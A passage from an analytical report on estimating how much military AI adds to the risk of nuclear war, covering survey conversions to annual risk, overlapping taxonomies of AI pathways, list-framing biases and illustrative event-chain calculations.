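annual hazard = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

probability over 30 years = 1 − (1 − P)^(30/T)

For the 2024 experts, P is 5% and T is about 21 years. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 21 years is 0.95, so the chance of avoiding one for a single year is 0.95^(1/21), or about 0.9976. The annual hazard is therefore 0.24%, and the probability over 30 years is 7.1%. By the same calculation, the superforecasters' 1% becomes 1.4% over 30 years.

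Scaling a risk in proportion to the number of years is nearly accurate when the risk is small, but gives too high a figure when it is larger. Tripling the Lugar survey's ten-year risk of 20% gives 60% over thirty years. The correct figure is 49%, because the first war can happen in a later decade only if there was no war in the earlier ones.

Even people who study nuclear war professionally can easily confuse annual risk with total risk. One participant in the 2024 survey estimated that there is about one close call a year, including secret ones, and that about one in 20 years would bring a catastrophe. The participant wrote down 5%, apparently as the forecast for 2045. But one in 20 years is a risk of 5% a year, or 66% over 21 years.

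| Survey and group | Outcome | Median forecast | Annual hazard | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock 1997, 11 experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 29% in 50 years | 0.68% | 19% |
| Lugar 2005, 79 experts | A nuclear attack | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% | 49% |
| PS21 2015, 50 experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 5% in 25 years, or 6.8% by 2030 | 0.21% or 0.45% | 6% or 13% |
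| XPT 2022, 37 superforecasters | One use kills over 1,000 people | 4% by 2030 | 0.51% | 14% |
| XPT 2022, 13 nuclear experts | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 3.4% by 2050 | 0.12% | 3.6% |
| XPT 2022, 88 superforecasters | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 1.83% by 2050 | 0.07% | 2.0% |
| 2024 survey, 110 experts | Over 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% | 7.1% |
| 2024 survey, 41 superforecasters | Over 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% | 1.4% |
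| 2024 survey, 401 members of the public | Over 10 million deaths | 10% by 2045 | 0.50% | 14% |

**The last column puts the forecasts on the same period, but they still cover different outcomes, so averaging them or reading them as a trend would be misleading.** The Lugar figure is the highest partly because a single bomb would count. The 2022 superforecasters gave a far higher probability to a use that kills 1,000 people than to one that kills a tenth of humanity, as they should have, since the first outcome includes the second. The forecasts also depend on who was asked. The PS21 experts gave a war that kills some 80 million people several times the probability that the 2024 superforecasters gave a war that kills 10 million.

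The conversion also assumes a constant hazard, which seems to match what the forecasters believed. The nuclear experts' answers in the XPT for 2030, 2050 and 2100 all work out at between 0.11% and 0.12% a year. The two Lugar answers imply 2.1% and 2.2% a year.

Assuming a constant annual risk doesn't suit a forecast made during a crisis. The Metaculus group put the chance of a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.35% for the rest of 2022. At that rate, the chance over 30 years would be about 13%, but only if every year were as dangerous as the first weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. However, the group thought the danger was close to the Cold War average, which others had put at about 0.4% a year.

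The annual hazard can also be applied to a shorter period if transformative AI arrives before the 30 years are up. If the median wait for transformative AI is 14 years, the expected period is 15.6 years, and the experts' hazard of 0.24% a year gives a risk of just under 4%. If the median wait is three years, the expected period is 4.3 years and the risk is about 1%.

### AI is already in the baseline

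The experts' 7.1% already includes the risk they expected AI to add, because Williams and colleagues asked for the probability of a catastrophe in the world as participants expected it to be. Multiplying 7.1% by Guest's 1.3, to get a total of 9.2% with 2.1 points due to AI, would therefore count AI twice.

There is good evidence that the participants were thinking about AI, or at least about what it might do. One cited "increasing use of emerging technologies which may lead to inadvertent escalation" as a concern. Others mentioned disinformation, cyberattacks and "disruptive technologies". The questionnaire for the main forecast also included questions about whether better detection would make missile submarines less reliable and whether nuclear states would promise to keep humans in control of launches. These relate to Guest's two largest pathways. In the second questionnaire, most experts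 thought that restricting AI in nuclear command would lower the risk, which makes sense only if they believed AI was raising it.

The survey figure is therefore P₁, the probability with the AI pathways operating, and the no-AI figure comes from dividing it:

P₀ = P₁ / 1.3

Removing the AI pathways lowers the experts' figure from 7.1% to 5.4%, with AI accounting for about 1.6 points (the parts add up to slightly less than the total because of rounding). The superforecasters' figure falls from 1.4% to 1.1%, and AI accounts for the other 0.3 points.

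Participants may have allowed for only part of AI's effect. Some probably didn't consider it, and the others were judging from the AI of early 2024. If the experts' figure included half of the effect that Guest describes, we would divide by 1.15 instead of 1.3. The risk without AI would then be 6.1%, AI would add 1.8 points, and the total would be 8.0%. Our estimate of 1.6 points could therefore be too low, but the increase can't exceed 2.1 points unless the 30% is wrong.

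By contrast, a baseline from the historical record should be multiplied by 1.3. Militaries used hardly any AI of the kind Guest describes for most of the years since 1945, so the record is close to a no-AI figure. It is less clear whether estimates from the 1997 and 2005 surveys already include AI's effect. Their respondents were forecasting a future with new technology, but few of them can have had machine learning in mind.

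Dividing by 1.3 doesn't remove any risk that forecasters attributed to transformative AI. Nobody told the 2024 participants to assume that it wouldn't arrive by 2045, and XPT forecasters listed its effect on nuclear risk among their main uncertainties. Some of the 5.4% may therefore come from scenarios that Guest's estimate excludes. A future survey could avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts that assume no transformative AI, one with the pathways operating and one without them.

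For now, the choice of baseline matters much more than the choice between multiplying and dividing. The middle half of the experts' 30-year forecasts ranges from 1.4% to 25%. Even if all of those experts accepted Guest's 30%, the amount AI adds would range from 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points.

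## Listing the pathways without gaps or double counting

Guest's total leaves out any route that isn't on the list, and an estimator may count a route twice if it appears in two places. The choice of categories can also influence the numbers people assign to them.

### Four published lists

In the post for Rethink Priorities, Guest chose the four pathways that seemed to be the main ones in the existing literature. Other writers divide the subject differently. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2022), describe six routes:

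- AI that takes part in launch decisions
- AI that speeds up a conflict and leaves people less time to think
- AI in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as power grids
- AI that spreads false information
- AI that helps hackers attack NC3
- wider military uses that upset the nuclear balance, such as tracking submarines.

SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) names three areas: NC3, nuclear delivery vehicles, and non-nuclear military systems. It concentrates on the last. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) names arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed.

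| Route | Guest | Maas and colleagues | SIPRI | AI Frontiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or disabling weapons needed for retaliation | Yes, 45% | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI deciding on a launch | Yes, 30% | Yes | Yes | Considered and rejected |
| People trusting faulty AI advice | Part of delegated launch | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Hacking of warning or command systems | Part of two pathways | Yes | Yes, through shared satellites | No |
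| Fabricated video and disinformation | Part of degraded information | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clashes involving autonomous conventional weapons | Yes, 5% | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Less time to decide | Only in clashes between machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI in supporting systems | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arms racing | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

AI Frontiers leaves out the threat to submarines and mobile launchers, which is Guest's largest pathway. SIPRI leaves out fabricated video. None of the four lists includes drones assassinating leaders or AI helping additional states build nuclear weapons.

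The lists also can't simply be merged, because they contain different kinds of entries. Guest's list includes an effect (reduced second-strike capability) and a type of weapon. The AI Frontiers list consists of mechanisms, and a single war could involve all of them. For example, an arms race might produce faster missiles, and a president with less time to respond might misjudge an ambiguous warning. Adding up separate estimates for racing, speed and miscalculation would count that war three times.

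### Routes missing from Guest's list

States have often tolerated being behind in an arms race. AI Frontiers gives the example of Germany, which launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain launched 29. China deters the United States today with about 16% as many warheads. Leaders may be less patient about AI because they fear that a rival who gets ahead will stay ahead permanently.

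Much of the danger from an AI race would come through pathways that Guest already counts. Maas and colleagues worry that racing states will adopt unsafe AI too early, which could make their nuclear systems less safe. If such a system launched a weapon by mistake, the war would be counted under delegated launch. A separate entry for arms racing should include only the remaining cases, such as an attack to stop a rival from gaining a permanent lead. If leaders attack because they fear a rival's future superintelligence, the war also falls outside an estimate for narrow AI, because the prospect of transformative AI caused it.

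Machine speed needs similar care. AI Frontiers focuses mainly on boost-glide missiles, which manoeuvre around sensors and could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Only part of this danger comes from AI. If a missile could manoeuvre almost as well with older guidance, it would also shorten the warning time in the no-AI comparison.

The spread of nuclear weapons is a clearer gap. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that language models could replace some of the specialists a weapons programme needs. Companies keep improving these models for commercial reasons, while the tools for detecting secret programmes have tended to improve in bursts after crises, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991.

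Allison and Herzog model this as a race between two indices, one for a state's ability to hide a programme and one for the rest of the world's ability to detect it. They start the hiding index at 20 and the detection index at 50, then simulate different rates of progress. These values are assumptions for comparing scenarios and can't be converted into a probability of war. Allison and Herzog also cite a sceptic who expects states to struggle to fit new technology into their nuclear programmes. But if AI did help a tenth state get the bomb, a war could follow decades later even if AI played no part in the launch.

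Assassination is harder to place. A small drone that recognises faces could kill a head of government, and the victim's country might wrongly blame a nuclear-armed rival. Parts of the technology are already in use. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's top nuclear scientist, with a remote-controlled machine gun. Maas and colleagues report that the operator was more than 1,000 miles away and that AI corrected for a delay of over a second and a half. An estimator could put a drone assassination under lethal autonomous weapons, but Guest describes that pathway in terms of glitches, runaway clashes and shifts in conventional strength, so the 5% probably doesn't allow for it.

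### Rules for drawing boundaries

AI-assisted hacking is a good test of any boundary rule, because Guest includes it under both second-strike capability and degraded information. One possible rule is to classify a war by the last step before launch that depended on AI. Another is to classify it by the leader's reason for launching. A third is to classify it by the AI system involved, as SIPRI does. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses much the same categories as SIPRI. The table applies each rule to four imagined cases.

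| Case | Last AI-dependent step | Leader's reason | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers disable some of a state's missiles, and it fires the rest before losing them | Disabling the missiles | Fear of losing weapons | Hacking tools |
| Hackers make a warning screen show an attack | Faking the warning | Belief in an attack | Hacking tools |
| Hackers feed false data to an AI warning system, which reports an attack | Misreading the data | Belief in an attack | Hacking tools or warning system |
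| Leaders wrongly suspect that hackers have hidden a real attack from them | Unclear, as no hacking took place | Belief in an attack | Hacking tools |

Sorting by system puts almost all hacking in one category. This is convenient for a funder considering a cybersecurity project, but it groups together wars that start in very different ways, and the third case fits two categories. Sorting by the last AI-dependent step puts that case in only one category, but it attributes all of the risk to the warning system and none to the hackers. It is also unclear how to apply this method when leaders act on a mere suspicion.

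Classifying pathways by the leader's reason for launching handles all four cases and separates Guest's two kinds of hacking, but it still needs a category for launches that no leader ordered. It also works badly for proliferation, because the leader of a new nuclear state could launch for any of the usual reasons, and the classification would not show AI's role. After a real war, a panel might never learn the leader's true reason.

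The usual labels for these reasons don't help much, because writers define them differently. Maas and colleagues call escalation "inadvertent" when a state acts on incorrect information. SIPRI uses the word when a state didn't expect its actions to lead to escalation, probably because it crossed a rival's threshold without realising. Writing the reason out in full, for example "believed that an attack had begun", is safer.

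The best solution is a grid with reasons for launch as rows and AI systems as columns. Each imagined war goes into one cell. If it involved several systems, it goes in the column for the system used in the last AI-dependent step. Estimators can then add up each row to see why launches happen, or each column to see which technology to restrict, and the overall total is the same either way. Guest's pathways are groups of cells. Delegated launch, for instance, combines launches that no leader ordered with those in which a leader believed a faulty AI adviser.

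The grid prevents double counting, but it doesn't show how much of the added risk to attribute to each cause. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept riskier automation when they fear for their second-strike capability. If such a state's automated submarine then fires by mistake and starts a war, the war goes in one cell, even though removing either the fear or the automation would have prevented it.

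### Uses of AI that could lower the risk

Guest mentions only one source on ways AI could lower the risk, a journal article arguing that it could strengthen nuclear stability. Guest didn't find it particularly convincing, but thought it might show what decision-makers believe, since NATO's director for nuclear policy was a co-author. A list of candidates would include:

- Better warning, which could rule out a false alarm sooner and give leaders more time to decide.
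- Verification of treaties. Allison and Herzog report that the test-ban treaty organisation uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from nuclear tests, and that intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade records.
- Defensive cybersecurity. States could use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own nuclear systems before an enemy exploits them.
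- Planning. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that AI could help analysts examine millions of scenarios, including ways for a war to end.

Horowitz and colleagues make the strongest case for such uses. They point out that automation has already made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and argue it could do the same for nuclear forces by increasing reliability, preventing accidents and giving leaders more time. But they are mainly describing older systems that follow rules written by people. Such systems work well in predictable settings and often badly in new ones. They thought machine learning was still too immature to run high-risk nuclear tasks without human control.

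The argument is therefore more convincing for tracking a missile, which obeys known physical laws, than for judging whether an enemy intends to attack. SIPRI similarly distinguishes what AI predicts well from what it doesn't. Militaries have also used rule-based automation in nuclear operations for decades, so some of the benefit isn't new. An estimate for the next 30 years should count only the benefit that new AI adds.

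A use of AI that lowers the risk needs its own line, with a negative number of percentage points. The same system may need two lines, because an AI warning system that gives leaders more time could also, as Messmer notes, report attacks that aren't happening. A single combined figure would hide both effects, and a funder might miss a cheap way to reduce the false alarms.

The benefits of defensive AI can also be double counted. If a defensive AI tool stops an attack by AI-assisted hackers, the estimator should lower the figure for the hacking pathway. If it stops hackers who would have succeeded without AI, it reduces risk that was already in the baseline, and the estimator should enter that reduction on a negative line.

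It is also best to divide only the harmful total into shares. In the earlier example, harmful uses add 3 percentage points and helpful uses remove 1. Delegated launch contributes 0.9 points, which is 30% of the harmful total but 45% of the net increase of 2 points. The four harmful shares of the net increase would add up to 150%, with helpful uses at minus 50%. If helpful uses removed all 3 points, the net increase would be zero and shares of it would be undefined.

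### How the list affects the numbers

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on how people respond to gaps in a list, which they describe again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each would cause. The full diagram had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the six branches missing. People who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share of failures to "all other problems".

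| Group | Share given to "other" with the full diagram | Correct share with branches missing | Share actually given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students moved only 16% and 28% of the missing share to "other". The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which seems a little harsh, but they still missed more than half of the missing share. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Gaps in a list can therefore lower the estimated total as well as distort the shares.

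Dividing a category has the opposite effect. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* reports that a branch seemed more important when it appeared as two branches. This is an example of what later researchers call partition dependence, in which the probabilities people assign depend on how the possibilities are divided. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little.

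The effect is real but varies in size. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four studies from 2003 with 603 Americans. When the wording of a question about a job applicant suggested two outcomes, an offer or no offer, the median answer was 70%. When the wording drew attention to ten candidates, the median was 50%. A question about the hottest day of the week showed a smaller difference. Neither a question about share prices nor a choice between two rewards showed a clear effect.

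A simple formula shows how much this might matter for Guest's split. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) models a judgment as a mix of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the listed possibilities are equally likely. Applied to n pathways, with a weight w on the evidence, this gives

judged share = w × share supported by the evidence + (1 − w) × 1/n

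With four pathways, the equal share is 25%. Guest gave autonomous weapons only 5%, and the evidence can't support a share below zero, so w must be at least 0.8. At that limit, the evidence would support shares of 50%, 31%, 19% and 0%, instead of Guest's 45%, 30%, 20% and 5%. If Guest had listed cyberattacks and drones as separate threats to second-strike capability, their combined share would have been 48% instead of 45%. If the formula is roughly right, the pull towards equal shares changes Guest's figures by only a few points.

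Missing pathways could matter more. Guest's split has no "other" category and doesn't need one, since the total covers only four pathways, but readers may take the 30% increase as AI's whole harmful effect. Suppose the risk is 10% with no harmful uses of AI, Guest's pathways add 3 percentage points, and missing pathways add another 0.75. AI then raises the risk by 37.5%, and the second-strike share of the increase falls from 45% to 36%. The missing pathways account for 20% of the increase, but an estimator who added an "other" category and was no better than the mechanics at imagining what belonged in it would give it only about 8%.

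Telling people that a list is incomplete isn't enough, because the error occurred in the car experiment even though the instructions warned that the categories probably didn't cover everything. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error: people may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust the diagram too much. Describing arms racing, proliferation and assassination before anyone gives an estimate would help with the first problem, and written boundary rules would help with the second. The list should still have an "other" line for routes that nobody has named.

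Estimators should also give each pathway a figure in percentage points before converting to shares, so that a high figure for one doesn't force the others down. They can compare the sum with a separate estimate of the total. To test whether the choice of list affects the figures, they can give one group Guest's four pathways and another group a longer list, then add the longer list's figures back into Guest's categories. Any difference between the groups beyond ordinary disagreement comes from the list. Asking for a range instead of a single number won't solve the problem, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same bias in people's lower and upper estimates.

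## Turning a pathway into a chain of probabilities

The yearly risk from a pathway such as delegated launch is too broad to judge directly. An event chain breaks the pathway into steps that people can examine one at a time. The estimator chooses a starting event, estimates how often it happens in a year, and lists everything that must follow before a nuclear war begins. The estimator then gives each later step a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the starting rate by these probabilities gives the yearly rate of war by that route, and adding the rates for separate routes gives a total.

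### The arithmetic

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, explain the method with a chain that Martin Hellman published in 2008. Hellman asked how often a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 would lead to full-scale war between the United States and Russia:

rate of war = rate of starting events × P(crisis, given a starting event) × P(nuclear use, given a crisis) × P(full-scale war, given nuclear use)

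Hellman counted three possible starting events in about 50 years, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three became a crisis. There is no record of the last two steps, so Hellman tried probabilities from 10% to 50% for each.

- Lowest: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002 a year
- Highest: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005 a year

Over 30 years, that is a risk of 0.6% or 14%. (At a yearly rate r, the probability over t years is 1 − e^(−rt).) Baum and colleagues think Hellman should have used ranges for the first two inputs as well, because with slightly different luck there might have been one starting event, or five.

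Each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and the easiest mistake is to use its average probability instead. Suppose relations between two states are tense 1% of the time, and two steps each have a 1% chance in calm periods and a 50% chance in tense ones. Each step's average is about 1.5%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.02%. Multiplying the chances separately for calm and tense periods, then weighting the results by how often each period occurs, gives 0.26%, about 12 times as much. Baum and colleagues note that a crisis makes false alarms more common, leaders more likely to believe them, and a deliberate first strike more likely. The usual remedy is to build one chain for crises and another for calm periods.

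### False alarms between the United States and Russia

Barrett and colleagues built such a chain in their 2013 model of inadvertent war. When an American sensor picks up a possible launch, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second type of sensor confirms it, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president. For a false alarm to cause a war, it has to get through these stages, and leaders then have to decide to fire. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia has a similar process.

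It joins four chains in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause a failure. The alarm can come from the usual causes, such as weather or a faulty chip, or from a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like the start of a war. Either kind can happen during a crisis or in calm, which makes four chains. Standards of evidence fall in a crisis, so a single first-stage alarm that nobody can explain in time may count as a serious warning.

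The data on false alarms are good for a few years, but the command that runs the American warning system has released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. From 1977 to 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year, 999 in all. They held two second-stage conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. No third-stage conference is known to have taken place in the United States. Barrett and colleagues treated Russia's reaction to the Norwegian rocket in 1995 as the one known third-stage case.

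There is almost no evidence on how often leaders would launch. For calm periods, the model uses one warning that led to no launch, as in Laplace's rule, which gives an average probability of one third. For crises there are no cases, so the model treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. These figures are very high for a decision that nobody has taken, and Barrett and colleagues concede that the weakness of their approach may be most obvious here.

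They then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. The table gives the yearly probability that either country launches in response to a false alarm.

| Result | Leaders might launch in calm or crisis | Leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Middle 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both keep missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.3% | 0.03% |
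| Median if both take their forces off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A median of 0.9% a year comes to 24% over 30 years, more than three times the 7.1% that the 2024 survey's experts implied for catastrophic nuclear war of every kind, though some launches would kill fewer than 10 million people. Barrett and colleagues checked their result against the 37 years without such a war since 1975, which rule out a rate above 8% a year with 95% confidence. Their estimate falls below that limit, as almost any model's would. Barrett and colleagues warn that some inputs are probably too high, that the total may be too low because the model leaves out many ways the system could fail, and that readers should trust the ranges and trends more than any single figure.

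Comparisons between rows and columns are more useful. On the model's assumptions, the two countries are in crisis only about 0.16% of the time, yet crises account for roughly half the mean risk, so a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. Time to decide also matters a great deal, so moving submarines away from coasts greatly reduces the risk. Terrorism adds little risk by comparison.

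If AI halved the rate of false alarms, the risk in the model would fall by less than half. The model estimates the probability that officers will resolve the next alarm safely from the alarms they have already resolved, and with fewer of those the estimate is lower. This effect is partly an artefact of the statistics, but something similar could happen in a real command post if staff who rarely see a false alarm become more likely to believe one.

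### Looking for missing routes

A model of false alarms says nothing about wars that begin in other ways. Baum and colleagues tried to list them all and arrived at 14 scenarios:

- Six start with a deliberate first strike. It can grow out of a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, and in each case the escalation can be intended or unintended.
- Four start with a nuclear explosion that isn't an act of war but looks like one: an unauthorised detonation, a bomb built by a non-state group, an accident at home or an accident abroad.
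- Four start with a false alarm, caused by a military exercise, a non-military event such as a research rocket, human error or a technical glitch.

They also collected 60 historical incidents, including the bombings of 1945, and sorted them by scenario. But they gave no probability for any scenario or for the total, because they thought the numbers would need "considerable guesswork" and would probably be quite wrong. Even a collection this large can show how often a chain starts and still not show how often it ends in nuclear war.

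The list is still a useful check on AI chains. A false report from an AI warning system fits under technical glitches. A war in which one side fears for its submarines fits under unintended escalation. An attack faked by hackers has no obvious place, since it is neither a glitch nor an operator's mistake. A submarine whose software fires on its own has no obvious place either. Baum and colleagues thought the list might be complete, but others can add scenarios to the model if it isn't.

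### How far apart the experts are

Where there is no historical data, an estimator can ask people for the missing probabilities. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) did this for *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They held three one-day workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, among them nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters.

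Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, making 12 in all. Every crisis began with 25 deaths and could then pass through six thresholds, numbered from zero:

| Threshold | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The opening crisis |
| 1 | 100 more deaths |
| 2 | The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon |
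| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state |

Participants had to estimate the chance of moving from each threshold to the next. They could also add jumps, for example straight from an alert to an attack on a US state. "Use" included any detonation outside the state's own territory, even a test.

The participants' estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. In one China scenario, the highest and lowest figures for an attack on a US state were twenty orders of magnitude apart. If the crisis happened once a second, the average wait for such an attack would be 11 seconds by one participant's numbers and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Kwong and colleagues tried to rank the three adversaries and the 12 crises, but found that differences this large make any ranking meaningless. A participant's field was not linked to the size of the estimate.

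Multiplication explains part of the spread. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000, while someone who says 1% gets 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold difference at each step becomes a 100,000-fold difference at the end. But Kwong and colleagues think the main cause is real disagreement about how escalation works. Participants disagreed about which route a war would take and whether the original quarrel would still matter once someone had used a nuclear weapon. They disagreed somewhat less about whether leaders could stop a nuclear war from growing. In about two thirds of cases, their figures implied that a nuclear war would most likely stop after the adversary's regional use, and that reaching a US state was the least likely outcome.

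This doesn't necessarily invalidate an estimate of AI's *relative* effect. Suppose AI doubles the chance of a nuclear alert, and every route to war passes through an alert. The risk of war then doubles too, whether it started at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 billion, because the steps that AI doesn't change cancel out of the ratio. Forecasters could therefore agree on Guest's 1.3 while disagreeing widely about the baseline.

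However, they would have to agree on the route. On average, each participant's figures implied a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would follow the one route, out of 16, that the participant thought most likely. But participants disagreed about which route that was, naming between five and eight different ones in every scenario. In one North Korean crisis, one participant was certain that escalation would pass through every threshold in order, and another was 99.999% sure that it would jump from the opening crisis to an attack on a US state. AI that doubled the chance of an alert would double the first participant's estimate of the risk and leave the second's almost unchanged.

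Some of this confidence may come from the design. The jumps were optional, which may have nudged people towards the step-by-step route, and some participants struggled with conditional probabilities even after practice. Kwong and colleagues also regret using a different adversary at each workshop, because it prevented them from comparing the groups directly. They advise other forecasters to show the uncertainty prominently and give no more than one significant figure.

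### A false warning from AI

A chain for one variant of Guest's delegation pathway could begin with a crisis between nuclear-armed states. An AI system then reports an attack that isn't happening, nobody catches the error in time, and leaders launch. **The inputs below are purely illustrative.**

0.05 crises a year × 2% × 5% × 10% = 0.000005 a year

That is one such war every 200,000 years, or a risk of 0.015% over 30 years. Guest's guess implies a risk about 30 times as large. On the expert survey's no-AI baseline of 5.4%, the four pathways add 1.6 percentage points over 30 years. Delegated launch accounts for 30% of that, which is a probability of about 0.00016 a year.

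The gap depends on the baseline. With the superforecasters' no-AI figure of 1.1%, Guest's share would be only about seven times larger. The gap also depends on what counts as a war, since the chain stops at a launch while both baselines count only wars that kill more than 10 million people. If 15% of mistaken launches led to a war that large, roughly what the typical expert's answers suggested, the chain's result would fall and the gap on the expert baseline would exceed a factor of 200.

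| Input | Illustrative value | Needed to match Guest if only this changed | Needed if all four rose together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises | 0.05 a year | 1.6 a year | 0.12 a year |
| AI causes a false warning in a crisis | 2% | 65% | 4.8% |
| Nobody catches it in time | 5% | Impossible | 12% |
| Leaders launch | 10% | Impossible | 24% |

Raising any one input alone can't plausibly close the gap. Even counting every incident in Baum and colleagues' collection as a crisis gives only about 0.8 crises a year. But raising every input by a factor of 2.4 closes the gap, and none of the resulting values in the last column is absurd. One crisis every eight years among nine nuclear states is easy to imagine, and 24% is below the launch probabilities that Barrett and colleagues assumed.

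The second and third inputs have to be set together because both depend on what counts as a "false warning". At the average rate for 1977–83, the United States alone would have about eight first-stage alarms in a three-week crisis. If any alarm at that level counts, AI might cause one in nearly every crisis, but officers would catch far more than 95% of them. If the term covers only warnings that already appear on two sets of sensors, 2% may be too high for the chance that AI causes one, and 5% too low for the chance that officers miss it. Raising the 2% because small errors are common, while keeping the 5% because serious errors are hard to catch, would count the danger twice.

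AI could also change several inputs at once. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, leaving less time to catch an error. It might also tempt states to delegate launches to automated systems, and they doubt that recent assurances to the contrary rule this out for every nuclear power. But *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI could also prevent false alarms by making early warning more accurate. Judging the evidence for any of these changes requires a closer look at AI inside nuclear command.

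### Are long chains bound to give small numbers?

A reader might suspect that the method produced a figure as low as 0.000005. Every extra step multiplies the result by a number below one, so an estimator can get almost any low figure by adding steps. For example, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten things that have to happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work at a cost comparable to human labor, gives them probabilities from 16% to 95%, and multiplies these to get 0.4%. Its authors acknowledge that such a framework is "almost fated to produce low odds". Raising the average probability of the ten steps from 58% to 80% would raise the result from 0.4% to 11%. The forecasts for AI progress published in November 2026 imply a far higher probability than the paper's.

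Splitting a step shouldn't change the answer if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The 5% chance that nobody catches an error could become a 20% chance that the second sensor fails to contradict it and a 25% chance that the officers then miss it, and the product would still be 5%. In practice, people tend to forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. A chain should therefore have only as many steps as the evidence can distinguish, and whoever builds it should also estimate the overall probability directly and investigate any large difference between that estimate and the product.

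Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned of two errors, using unconditional probabilities and leaving out parallel routes, and believed they had avoided both. The false-warning chain makes the second error, because it starts only in crises. In Barrett and colleagues' model, about half the mean risk arose in calm periods. If the same were true of the risk from AI's errors, adding a calm-time chain would double the total to 0.00001 a year.

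It also assumes that a person makes the final decision. Rethink Priorities counts full delegation in the same pathway, although Guest was sceptical that states would choose it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a state in a crisis has handed the launch to a machine, and that the machine is as likely to see a false attack as the warning system was:

0.05 × 2% × 2% = 0.00002 a year

No remaining step lets someone catch the error or refuse to fire, so this arrangement, though unlikely, carries four times the risk of the original chain. The three chains together come to 0.00003 a year, which makes Guest's figure about five times that total instead of 30 times. Readers who agree with AI Frontiers that fears of AI launching nuclear weapons are overdone would replace the 2% with a much lower figure.

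Chains are harder to add together when they share causes. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use similar chains to study how smaller wars could draw in great powers, and treat the pathways as independent. They note that this could make the total too low, because pathways can reinforce each other, or too high, because a common driver such as the spread of AI may be counted more than once.

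Shared causes also affect how wrong the final number could be. If each of the four inputs in the false-warning chain is typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, some will cancel and the product will typically be off by a factor of about nine. If one mistaken belief, such as too much faith in human operators, pushes all four the same way, the product will be off by a factor of 81. Guest's figure for delegated launch differs from the chain's result by more than independent errors would comfortably explain, but by much less than shared errors could produce.

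## Judging the risk to retaliatory forces

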